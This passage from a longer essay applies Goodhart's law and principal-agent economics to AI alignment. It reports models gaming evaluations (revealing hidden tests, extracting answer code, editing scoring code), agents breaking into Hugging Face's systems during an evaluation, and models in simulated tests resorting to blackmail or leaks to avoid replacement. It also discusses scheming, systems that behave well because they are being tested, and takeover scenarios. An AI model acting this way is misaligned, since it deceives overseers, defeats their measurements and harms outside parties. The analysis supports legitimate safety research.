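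All of this assumes that the size of an error is unrelated to the quality of the answer. Under that assumption, even the worst selection leaves us no worse off than a random choice. If the worst answers have the largest errors, selection can do worse than that, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the true value falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also drop the assumption and find an example in which a somewhat lighter tail makes the true value fall faster, so the rule that heavier tails are worse also has exceptions. But they find that when errors follow a bell curve and vary less than true values do, a link between error and quality does not make a harmless case harmful.

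These theorems are about idealised distributions, and the hard part is finding out which distribution applies in a real case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy tails are common where an algorithm changes the people it serves. They simulated a recommendation system whose designers underestimated how much users' tastes drift towards whatever the system shows them. Across 100,000 versions of the system, predicted and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. But the version with the highest predicted satisfaction scored 986 for actual satisfaction, while the best version scored 56,539. They don't claim that this toy example shows what happens in practice.

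*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of models for legal reasoning, tries to detect the failure during training. It tracks the correlation between proxy reward and true reward over a moving window and treats a drift from 1 towards 0 as a sign of trouble. This method requires the true reward, which developers usually lack. A vanishing correlation can also be a false alarm. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that in the bell-curve case, the correlation among top scorers goes to zero while the true value keeps rising, which they call the benign form of Goodhart's law.

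### What machine learning already knew

Machine learning researchers have long called a similar failure overfitting. A model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples along with the real pattern, so its score on those examples keeps improving while its performance on new ones gets worse. The standard precaution is to hold back some data, test the model on it during training, and stop training when its score on that data starts to fall. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a limited set of examples, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang take a similar view.

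In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, overfitting comes from chance patterns in the old records, while Goodhart bias comes from applicants who alter the new ones. A penalty on large weights reduces both, because a model with smaller weights fits chance patterns less closely and gives applicants less reason to cheat. They are still separate problems, since a lender with unlimited clean records would avoid overfitting but face just as much manipulation.

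Goodhart's law, a name borrowed from economics, may not give machine learning anything new, because the explanations mostly come from machine learning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* invokes the law, but the cause it gives is the extremal one, outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data. Specialists already knew that models are unreliable on unfamiliar data.

Some well-known results in machine learning also conflict with the simple rule that optimizing hard for a proxy ruins it. Very large networks that fit their training data perfectly often do best on new data. In some experiments, the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the fit to the training data improves. Someone who knew only the simple rule would have stopped when the error rose, before it fell again.

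Still, the name "Goodhart's law" draws attention to a mistake that the word "overfitting" tends to hide, which is using data that record the wrong thing. The remedies for overfitting are more data of the same kind, or a test on held-back data of the same kind, and neither corrects this mistake. A system trained to predict clicks may predict tomorrow's clicks very well, but a test on held-back clicks will not show whether its users wish they had spent the evening differently.

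### Several faults under one name

The choice of measure matters as much as the pressure on it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares two ways of picking the best of N answers. With a trained verifier, the true score peaked at around N = 512 and fell to 0.10 by N = 2,048. With a verifier that runs the answer, the true score kept rising and reached 0.83. Both measures were targets, but only the trained verifier stopped working. The paper's conclusion that reality is the one reward nothing can game is too strong, because developers can usually run only a limited set of tests, and a capable system may find out what they are.

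This happened when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In one task the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

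METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

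As Goodhart's law would lead us to expect, the score stopped reflecting ability. But the law gives no reason to expect a 24-fold spread rather than a 2-fold one, and it groups together problems that need different fixes. The model could get at hidden material, which better-sealed tasks would prevent. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat, so the instructions may account for part of the cheating rate. A third problem, unrelated to targets, is the shortage of long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so estimates in that range would be shaky even for a model that never cheated.

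NIST, the US standards agency, reports that other evaluators found a similar mixture. Some models changed the tests or the scoring code. Others searched the internet for the answers. When evaluators at Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many of the benchmarks, scores dropped by about 15%, but blocking a site doesn't stop a model from editing the scoring code.

Hugging Face was also the victim of the most serious case, in which OpenAI agents broke into its systems while working on an evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* recounts that one of the outside investigators had expected them to be after the answers.

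Goodhart's law fits both accounts equally well, since the agents were preoccupied with a score in both, so it could not have helped the investigators choose between them. The choice matters in practice because better protection for the answer keys would not stop agents that are trying to find out how they will be judged. The law is also about what happens to measures, whereas the worst part of this incident was a break-in at another company, which would have been just as bad if every score had stayed accurate.

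In one respect, though, these cases are closer to Goodhart's original case than the reward-model experiments are. The banks of the 1970s worked out what the rules rewarded and changed their behaviour, and the agents in both of METR's reports did something similar. The lack of anyone responding strategically to the measure is therefore a good objection to applying Goodhart's law to best-of-n sampling, but a weaker one for capable agents that reason about how people will score them.

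### A warning before the details are known

The best defence of a loose law is that people often have to decide how far to trust a measure before anyone knows how it will fail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang can identify the harmful tails, but they also point out that developers usually cannot observe the true goal and so cannot measure the errors. Testing under mild pressure may also mislead developers, because at the lowest threshold in the table above, the power law looks slightly better than the bell curve.

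A developer in this position can reasonably act on the general warning. El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude that a correlation between measure and goal is not a strong argument that maximising the measure is safe. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the law as a safety risk for general-purpose AI on the same grounds, because the harder we optimise, the more we select models with large errors. The general warning is enough to justify the advice in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) to check the final system against human judgements that were not used in training, and against prompts designed to make it fail.

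METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol contains a warning of this kind. The model misbehaved fairly openly, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared the incidents. If future models show much less misbehavior, METR says it could become more concerned, because they may have learned to avoid detection. The rate of detected cheating would then also have become a bad measure. We can see that a falling rate would be ambiguous without knowing how a model would learn to avoid detection. METR adds that resolving the ambiguity would take deep access to a developer's internal systems.

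Goodhart's law is useful at this stage because it is broad, but that also makes it weak evidence. It is consistent with the true score levelling off or collapsing, and with agents stealing answers or studying the scorer. An evaluator who knew only Goodhart's law would have been right to distrust the 270-hour figure, but would still have had to read the model's attempts to decide whether to seal the tasks, reword the instructions or write longer tasks.

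## The principal-agent problem: from hired managers to AI systems

A company owner can see the profits but not how the manager spends the day. An evaluator is in much the same position when they can see a model's score but must read its attempts to learn how it got that score. Economists call the owner the principal and the manager the agent, and they try to find which arrangement between them would work best, given what each can see.

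The classic treatment is Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). A founder who owns a whole company pays the full price of every office luxury himself. If he sells 90% of the shares and stays on as manager, each dollar spent on the office costs him only ten cents, so he will probably spend more. Investors expect this and offer less for the shares, which gives the founder a reason to accept auditors. Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, and the loss that remains after both.

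### Hidden information and hidden action

Hidden information, also called adverse selection, is something the agent knows before the two sides make a deal. Suppose half the used cars in a market are worth $10,000 to a buyer and half are worth $4,000, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer will then pay at most $7,000 for any car. If the owners of the good cars want at least $8,000, they will keep them, and a buyer who understands this will pay no more than $4,000. The good cars go unsold, even though buyers would pay what the owners want if they could identify them.

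Hidden action, or moral hazard, is something the agent does after the deal that the principal can't observe, like the founder's spending. Suppose a project pays 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Without hard work from the agent, it succeeds with probability 0.4. Hard work raises that to 0.8 but costs the agent 10. The principal sees only whether the project succeeded, and she can't fine the agent for failure, so pay can't be negative. Both care only about their average gain, and the agent would accept any deal that leaves it no worse off than doing nothing.

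A fixed wage doesn't help, because the agent would collect it either way. So the principal offers a bonus b for success. An agent who works hard expects 0.8b − 10, and one who takes it easy expects 0.4b. Hard work is worthwhile for the agent when

0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.4b

which means that the bonus must be at least 25. With that bonus the agent expects 20 in pay and has 10 left after the cost of the effort. This 10 is the agency rent, the agent's gain beyond the least it would accept. The principal keeps 0.8 × (100 − 25), or 60. If she offered no bonus she would keep 40, so she does better to pay it.

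If the principal could watch the agent, she could pay exactly 10 for the effort and keep 70. Here the rent only moves money from one party to the other, but with a less valuable project, hidden action destroys value. If success paid only 40, hard work would still benefit them jointly, since it would add 16 to the expected proceeds and cost 10. But the principal would keep only 12 after paying the bonus, and she can keep 16 by offering no bonus. So she offers none, and the net gain of 6 is lost.

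The rent also depends on the rules. If the principal could fine the agent 10 for failure and pay 15 for success, the difference would still be 25, so the agent would still work hard, but its expected pay would be exactly 10 and it would earn no rent. Monitoring also reduces the rent. If an inspector catches half of all idle agents before payday and cancels their bonus, an idle agent collects it with a probability of only 0.2. A bonus of about 16.7 is then enough, and the rent falls to about 3.3. The principal should be willing to pay the inspector up to 6.7. Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that any signal can improve a contract of this kind if it reveals something about effort that the outcome alone doesn't. The economist Robin Hanson later objected that one well-known account of AI risk implies implausibly large agency rents.

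Most jobs involve several tasks, some easier to measure than others, a situation Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed in 1991. If a software company pays programmers for each finished feature, it will get more features and messier code, because programmers have limited time and will move it from tidying code to the work that pays. The principal can sometimes protect the unmeasured task by paying less for the measured one, so the company may do better with a smaller bonus, or none, even if it can count features perfectly. Campbell described a similar problem in schools that teach to the test, but without this explanation or remedy.

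### Contracts with gaps

All of this assumes that the parties can write down what should happen in each case, but real contracts are incomplete. In the 1980s Oliver Hart, working with Sanford Grossman and later with John Moore, studied the consequences. Suppose a publisher hires a printer under a contract that covers ordinary print runs but doesn't mention rush jobs. Then one of the books wins a prize, and the publisher wants 50,000 copies by Friday. If the printer owns the press, he can hold out for a high price, but if the publisher owns it, she can order the run. The owner decides what happens in cases the contract doesn't cover, and because both sides know this in advance, ownership also affects who will invest in a better press.

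Holmström and Hart shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for their work on contracts, so anyone who could describe an AI failure in their terms could draw on a much better established theory than Goodhart's footnote.

### Two agency problems in one project

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made the connection in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about machines that greatly outperform people at almost all intellectual work. He called the task of keeping such a machine from harming its makers' interests the control problem. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book's chapter on the problem, he divided it into two principal-agent problems. The first is the familiar one, in which a sponsor wants an employee to carry out the sponsor's wishes. In the second, a developer wants the same from an AI.

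A government that pays for an AI project can't be sure the programmers will act in its interest. Bostrom thought ordinary management could deal with much of this problem through background checks, records of who changed which code, and independent auditors. These precautions slow the work, so project leaders who believe they are in a close race may skimp on them.

He considered the second problem unprecedented, and a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also treats it as unique to building a superintelligent AI. Employers learn about a new employee from a trial period, and engineers learn about a new machine from small tests. But a system that can plan may behave well because it is being tested. Economists call this a hidden information problem, since the developer wants to know what type of system she has and a bad type can act like a good one.

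Bostrom still saw some use for audits. If people check a random sample of a system's answers and find them all correct, they can trust that most of the others are correct too, which takes much less work than checking everything. This only works for answers that people could have checked, because a deceptive system might answer honestly only where it expects that people can check.

Bostrom took the terms and the picture of two parties from economics but very little of the theory, since he thought the standard techniques applied only to the first problem, managing the people who build the AI. He used the comparison to explain the second problem, managing the AI itself. A reader who has managed contractors understands the first problem at once, and then only has to accept that what the contractors build may need managing too.

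### The reward function as a contract

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, who works in law and economics, borrowed much more from economics in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They begin with the complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that sets the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. Such a contract would align the agent perfectly with the principal, but in practice people can rarely write one.

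They argue that a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's actions, is in the same position. Its designers intend it to give the right reward everywhere, but it may do so only in the situations they had in mind. The condensed conference version, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), pairs the reasons for gaps in contracts with the reasons for errors in rewards:

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified |
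|---|---|
| The parties can't think of every contingency | The designers can't either, so the system causes side effects |
| Working out and drafting more terms costs too much | More design and engineering costs too much |
| A court couldn't verify whether someone had met the term | Nobody knows how to make a system learn it |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designers plan to revise the reward |
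| The parties expect a third party to settle disputes | The designers expect a third party to fill the gaps |
| One party has strategic reasons to leave something out | The designers hide something from the system, or the system tries to preserve its reward |

An employment contract can't easily tie pay to good judgement, because a court couldn't verify it. A developer can't reward good judgement directly either, until someone knows how to train a system to recognise it. Leaving gaps in a contract can also be sensible when the parties plan to renegotiate it. Two companies that expect to know more in six months may prefer a short contract now, and a designer may prefer a rough reward that she can revise.

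The last row covers two different situations. A seller may avoid raising a possible defect during negotiations because mentioning it would reveal something. Designers sometimes deliberately withhold information from a system, and a more advanced system might withhold information from people if it predicted that they would rewrite its reward once they learned it.

### Courts, norms and a vase

The fifth row is the weakest match, since a judge can complete a contract but ordinarily can't complete a reward function. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield spend much of their argument on that difference. They use an example from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and somebody later puts a vase in its path. The reward covers only boxes, so the robot ignores the vase.

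Now suppose a person takes the job, under a contract that pays her per box and doesn't mention vases. She will walk around the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this by implied terms, obligations that everyone understands to be part of the contract although nobody wrote them into it. If she breaks the vase, her employer may charge her for it or fire her, other employers may hear about it, and she may feel ashamed. Courts supply some implied terms when they interpret ambiguous agreements or fill gaps in them. Others come from social norms, which people enforce by criticizing those who break them or refusing to work with them again.

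The same person would not always protect the vase. If the boxes held medical equipment that trauma patients urgently needed, she might reasonably knock the vase over. If the vase were sacred to those patients, she might hesitate again. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want a system that can predict which actions a community would condemn in a given context, and that counts such condemnation against an action. They don't propose to program the community's norms into the machine, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract.

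Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that outside penalties, such as damages or the loss of future work, seem hard to apply to an AI system. But people also punish themselves. Adam Smith described the ability to view one's own conduct through the eyes of an "impartial spectator", and they think this has a natural counterpart in a machine. Designers could give the system a negative reward whenever it predicts that people would judge an action wrongful.

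The account of the human worker is persuasive because most people have filled gaps in instructions they were given. The paper conjectures that any robust solution for AI will need something similar, but it reports no experiment that tests this. Its remedy also brings back the problem of proxies, because predicted disapproval is itself a measure that someone has to build and train. If the system predicts how people will actually react, it can reduce the predicted disapproval for breaking the vase by hiding the pieces. To avoid this, it would have to predict how people would react if they knew everything it had done, which is harder to train because people can only judge what they see.

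### What contract theory suggests looking for

The comparison is more useful as a guide to where to look for failures. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" if its reward merely differs from what people want, since it will then pursue its own reward even at their expense. Economists also warn that when a job has several tasks, strongly rewarding the part that can be measured may damage the part that can't, and this applies directly to AI systems.

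A "strongly strategic" system would go further and resist changes to its reward or manipulate people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are more tentative about these systems, which may never exist, but they find several results in economics that might apply.

A boss who has both the right to overrule a subordinate and the information to do it gives the subordinate less reason to find things out. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole showed that the boss can therefore sometimes do better by staying uninformed. For AI, this suggests that an off switch is not enough for control, because people also need to know when to use it, and a strategic system might not tell them.

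Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a degree can signal ability even if it teaches nothing. Suppose employers pay 10 more to workers with a degree, and getting the degree costs an able worker 6 but a less able one 14. Only the able workers will get it, so the degree identifies them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human input might identify a well-aligned system in the same way, provided that a badly aligned one would lose more by being overruled. That condition is hard to meet, because a badly aligned system might lose little by asking for help if it expected good behaviour now to earn it more freedom later.

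Their third suggestion comes from renegotiation. When a contract turns out to require the wrong thing, the other party can demand payment for changing it, and bargaining starts from the old terms. People who discover they gave a strongly strategic system the wrong reward might similarly have to compensate it for accepting a different one.

The slides for Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's May 2018 talk, *AI Alignment and Incomplete Contracting*, call for research programmes in both engineering and social science. Their paper also circulated in the University of Southern California's legal studies series. By January 2020, *Learning from Learning Machines* was using the comparison between contracts and rewards in a discussion of rules and social norms. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat the reward's designer as a player who anticipates the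 language model's response. They find that exaggerating a user's preferences can serve the user better than stating them accurately, although they don't use the tools of contract theory.

### Agency in economics and agency in law

Lawyers have a much older idea of agency, which *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) combines with the economic one. Noam Kolt, who teaches law and computer science at the Hebrew University, counts the paper by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield among the most important earlier work, but notes that it omits the common law of agency and predates the current way of building AI agents. He opens with the example of Operator, a system OpenAI released in January 2025 that could order groceries or book flights by typing and clicking in a web browser.

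In economics, "agent" describes a structural relationship between two parties. A driver with car insurance is an agent of the insurer in this sense because the insurer bears part of the cost of accidents and can't see how carefully he drives. He is an agent even though he hasn't agreed to act for the insurer and doesn't owe it the loyalty that a lawyer owes a client.

In common law, agency is a relationship of trust that carries duties. Kolt takes his definition from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative American summary of the subject: the principal and the agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under her control. Software may not be able to agree to anything, so an AI system may fit the economic definition easily but the legal one only by analogy.

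Kolt uses economic theory to help show how an agency problem is structured, and agency law to provide principles for dealing with it. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. An economist would notice that the user can see the profits but not the methods. A lawyer would ask whether the agent has authority to use any website it likes, when it must report to the user or ask for consent, whether it may pass part of the job to another agent, and who is liable if it causes harm. Kolt groups such issues under information, authority, loyalty and delegation.

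Agency law helps here because an instruction like this one is extremely incomplete. An economist would usually try to improve the incentives. Agency law also gives the agent duties in situations the instructions don't cover, much like the implied terms in the vase case.

Lawyers took up the subject independently of AI researchers. Lawrence Solum asked in 1992 whether an AI could be a legal person, and several articles in the following decade discussed whether computers could make binding contracts. Lawyers and AI researchers could both use the vocabulary of agency to describe the same problem. A lawyer who knows what goes wrong when an estate agent secretly works for both sides already has a good idea of what loyalty would mean for an AI assistant that recommends products.

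Kolt argues that the old solutions of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work poorly on AI systems that make decisions nobody can interpret and act at great speed and scale. He therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support inclusivity, visibility and liability. He uses the analogy mainly to identify the questions that designers and regulators need to answer.

### Is scheming an old problem?

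In January 2026, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar made the stronger claim, in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, that AI researchers have been inventing names for things economists had already described. They focus on systems where one language model divides a job among several others and combines their results, but they also apply the argument to human supervisors.

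The supervisor can't see everything, because each worker model has read material that the others haven't, its weights are hard to interpret, and the reasoning it shows may not be what produced its answer. Checking all this takes a lot of work. A person who needs longer to check a job than to do it has no reason to delegate it, and a supervising model can read only a limited amount of text at once.

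Rauba and colleagues define scheming as deliberately withholding or distorting information to advance a goal that conflicts with the principal's. They classify what AI researchers call "covert subversion", where a system is already acting against its principal and hiding it, as hidden action. They classify "deferred subversion", where a system behaves well to gain trust that it can exploit later, as hidden information about the agent's type. They consider both newer labels unnecessary.

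One advantage of the older categories is that each has its own remedies. Better monitoring, or rewards tied to outcomes, can reduce hidden action. Hidden information calls for screening, which uses tests that the wrong type of agent would find hard to pass. A developer who responded to deferred subversion only by monitoring a deployed system more closely might find nothing wrong until it was too late.

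Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that the two categories are less distinct for AI than for people. A car seller keeps a secret before the sale, while an employee slacks off after being hired, but it isn't clear when anyone contracts with a language model. They suggest treating deployment outside the developer's security team as the moment of contract. This is workable, but the moment is their choice, and the distinction between the two types of scheming is only as clear as that moment.

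Rauba and colleagues' argument also needs the agent to have a conflicting goal, and agency theory does little to show that an AI system would have one. Economists can usually assume that an employee would rather have more money and less work. Rauba and colleagues rely instead on simulated tests in which models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaks when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. They answer the objection that language models may not be rational by saying that developers explicitly train them to optimise objectives. But they are worried about goals that nobody explicitly instilled, and training a system to pursue one objective is not much evidence that it will rationally pursue a different one.

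The paper makes a good case that scheming would be an agency problem if it occurred, which is a weaker claim than saying that agency theory predicts scheming. The remedies are still at an early stage. Rauba and colleagues propose research on audits, reputation systems and tournaments for AI agents, but do not test any of them. The older terms are also less specific than the newer ones, since "hidden action" covers both an employee who works slowly and a system that secretly undermines its overseers.

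### Whose agent is it?

Most of these comparisons have a single principal. Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, argues that this leaves out much of the problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) places failures on three axes. The objectives axis is about whether the system's formal objective captures what the principal wants, and the information axis is about whether people can observe and verify what the system does. The principals axis is about whose interests count, among developers, companies, users and the people the system affects.

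Improving a system on one axis does not necessarily improve it on the others. A system might have a perfect objective and still fail because nobody can check its output. It might also be accurate and transparent but serve one group at another's expense. In predictive policing, for example, a model learns from records of past arrests, which are a biased proxy for crime. The neighbourhoods it affects most are the least able to correct it. A police force could be satisfied with such a system while those neighbourhoods had good reason to object.

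LaCroix also identifies a difference between human and artificial agents. In the idealised economic model, a principal with full information can write a contract that overcomes conflicting interests. In the worked example, a principal who could watch the agent would get full effort without paying any rent. In LaCroix's view, an AI system has no values of its own, only the objective that people program into it, so the conflict arises because people cannot specify that objective completely.

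This fits a misspecified reward well, but not inner misalignment, in which training produces a goal that differs from the reward. It also conflicts with the view of Rauba and colleagues that models can acquire goals nobody gave them.

LaCroix concludes that alignment is fundamentally a matter of governance, and that people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. His third axis supports this better than the other two, where engineers can do a lot by improving objectives and making systems easier to inspect. The third axis also uses "principal" more broadly than economists do. They would normally call someone harmed by a deal between two others a third party, because that person has delegated nothing. Calling the residents of a heavily policed neighbourhood principals amounts to claiming that they should have a say in what the system does.

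Agency theory can't establish that claim, though economists have long worked on a related difficulty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest only on individuals' assessments of their own welfare. Someone has to make a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and the result will inevitably conflict with some people's values.

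## Where AI systems differ from the agents of economics

Anyone who borrows a theory from economics also has to account for what economists have found with it, which is mostly that people can live with agency problems. Owners who hire managers more knowledgeable than themselves lose something by it, but still end up better off than if they had hired nobody. In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson used these findings to argue against a well-known warning about AI, and the debate that followed showed where the comparison between machines and hired agents fails.

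### Christiano's two failures

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published *What failure looks like* in March 2019. He thought the stereotype of AI catastrophe, in which one malicious system surprises its makers and quickly takes over, was probably wrong, and he described two other ways a catastrophe could happen.

One difference is that AI makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure than at reaching other goals. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether to vote for Alice can't learn how by trial and error, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap. Companies would pursue profit until that mostly meant manipulating customers and regulators, and police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them.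 People would fix the measures until doing so became too complicated for them. Because many people would be getting richer, even the well-informed could disagree about whether anything was wrong. He wrote that in the short term, the loss of control might not look very different from lobbying or from principal-agent problems in human institutions.

The other failure involves systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that wanted influence for its own ends would score well, since doing the job is a good way to get more power. Christiano didn't claim to know how often training would produce one. Influence is useful for many goals, which suggests such systems could be common. But training changes a system gradually, so it might give the system roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough to scheme. If influence-seekers did appear, developers would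 struggle to remove them, because any test for good behaviour also rewards systems that only look well behaved. The influence-seekers would stay useful until a war, a cyberattack or some other shock made recovery impossible, and then stop cooperating.

### Hanson's reply

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) drew on the economic literature on agency to object to Christiano. He had made the same kind of objection years earlier to Yudkowsky, who feared that a small AI might improve itself so fast that it took over the world in a weekend. Hanson replied that innovation has nearly always come in small steps spread across many industries.

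Any agent that uses real resources has to be paid for, and it earns rents on top of that when nobody else can see everything it knows and does. The principal may also get less of what she wants, which Hanson calls agency failure. He finds it plausible that both losses grow roughly in proportion to the activity. In the earlier example of a bonus for success, the principal keeps 60 on average and the agent gains a rent of 10. If everything doubles, so that success pays 200 and hard work costs 20, the rent doubles to 20, but the principal is still better off because the amount she keeps also doubles, to 120.

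More capable AI should then bring both larger rents and larger benefits. Hanson accepted that AI systems might earn and save until they owned most of the world's capital, but he considered that a separate and familiar worry. He took Christiano to mean that the losses would outgrow the benefits until people were catastrophically worse off, and he knew of nothing in the literature that supported this.

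Hanson's list of things that economists have found make agents harder to manage doesn't include intelligence. It does include hidden information and actions, noisy measures of results, impatience, aversion to risk, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can easily coordinate. Standard models already assume that agents reason perfectly, which Hanson counts as being infinitely smart, and the agents in these models typically earn modest rents. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who must choose ministers to run the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse with abler ministers, and Hanson suspects the child would do better.

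He accepted that something special about AI might justify the scenario. But Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent", and he thought anyone who called AI a radical exception had to make the case for it. He added that even if the problem were severe, it was too early to work on it, just as it would have been far too early to worry about nuclear weapons in the year 1000.

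That last point is out of date, since researchers can now study AI agents that cheat on tests and break into other companies' systems. The rest of Hanson's argument is harder to dismiss, but several items on his list seem to fit AI fairly well. Copies of one model may coordinate more easily than human strangers do, and Rauba and colleagues treat information hidden from a supervisor as one of the two defining features of systems built from language models. We could agree with Hanson that intelligence does no harm by itself and still expect these agents to be harder to manage than people.

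### Deposed kings

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, gave examples of real child monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, published in May 2019. Richard III, the "protector" of Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator removed him.

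Economists mostly study agents where institutions are strong and courts punish those who behave too badly. In politics those protections have often been weaker, and agents have done much worse things. So the rents in the economic literature may be modest in large part because courts limit what agents can do. Armstrong concluded that Hanson's argument depends entirely on the assumption that institutions or rivals will stop AI systems from abusing their power. He didn't think we could rely on that, but he said the question needed its own investigation.

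A commenter pointed out that Armstrong's list of deposed child rulers has an obvious selection bias, because it leaves out those who kept their thrones. To find out whether a wide gap in ability makes delegation more dangerous, we would have to compare how often advisers deposed children with how often they deposed adults. Armstrong replied that he had only meant to give examples of a kind of agency failure that economists rarely list. The examples do show that such failures happen, but not that a smarter minister is more dangerous.

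Another commenter thought Hanson had not answered Christiano's question. Hanson asked whether AI agents would be dangerous on average, while the commenter took Christiano to be asking how likely it was that at least one powerful system would be. That likelihood can be high even when a typical system is quite safe. If each of 1,000 systems independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning on its principal, the chance of at least one betrayal would be about 63%.

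### What rents leave out

The most detailed answer came from *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), for which Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario implied enormous rents. He said it didn't. In his view, ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer, and unless they came into conflict with people, people would be worse off only relative to them. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms as long as there is no conflict.

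The main loss then comes when the systems use what they have earned. Carlier and Davidson compare this to a worker who buys a gun with her wages and later shoots her employer. The shooting is a great loss to the employer, but it isn't part of the worker's rent. Agency theory can be used to estimate how much an agent will earn, but not what it will do with those earnings.

Hanson could therefore be right about rents and Christiano about the danger. But Carlier and Davidson admit that Hanson's reading was reasonable, since Christiano had written that people would be getting richer "for a while". They also report the researcher Ben Garfinkel's objection that people have used more and more proxies since the industrial revolution, and optimised them harder, while life has kept getting better. That counts against any version of the story in which proxies alone make people poorer.

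Rents can also fail to reflect harm done during the task itself. Suppose the agent in the bonus example has an option the principal has never thought of. It costs the agent nothing and always registers as success, but it earns the principal nothing and does 500 of damage.

| What the agent does, with a bonus of 25 | Agent's average gain | Principal's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Works hard | 10 | 60 |
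| Takes it easy | 10 | 30 |
| Uses the hidden option | 25 | −525 |

The agent will use the hidden option, which raises its gain by 15 and leaves the principal 585 worse off than honest work would. Judged by the rent alone, the agent would look only slightly more expensive. Rent measures what the agent gets, and an agent may gain very little from something that ruins its principal, so the rent would still be 25 if the damage were 5 million.

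Carlier and Davidson thought rents were a better measure for accidents of this kind than for Christiano's scenario, because the harm happens while the agent is doing its job. They expected such accidents to involve very high rents, but the example shows that they can happen without very high rents.

Economists have broader measures. Jensen and Meckling counted the loss that remains after monitoring as part of agency costs, and Rauba and colleagues use "agency loss" for the gap between what the principal intended and what the system does. Either measure would include the 585. But a better measure doesn't refute Hanson, because he also distinguished rents from agency failure. He could still say that economists have studied failures of every kind and found none on this scale.

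### Options nobody listed

In nearly all of those studies, the principal knows everything the agent could do, even if she can't see which of these it does. In the bonus example, she loses 525 because the hidden option never occurred to her. If she had known about it, she would have seen that any bonus makes the damage the agent's best choice. She would have offered none and kept 40, assuming that an agent with nothing to gain does no damage. If she only suspected that such an option existed, offering the bonus would be worthwhile only if she put the chance below about 3.4%.

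This kind of surprise is central to the older scenarios of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which a system suddenly becomes far more capable and finds a way to reach its goal that its designers hadn't imagined. Carlier and Davidson observe that the standard models exclude such surprises by assumption, so they can't show that such surprises won't happen. They asked the microeconomist Daniel Garrett about an example they had half remembered from a book by Stuart Russell. A principal pays an agent to reduce carbon dioxide, and the only method she knows is to capture it. If a chemical reaction could also reduce it but would indirectly kill everyone, she may be paying the agent to kill everyone. Garrett suspected that economists give such cases little attention because the conclusion is so immediate, and he warned against taking the literature as evidence that they cannot happen.

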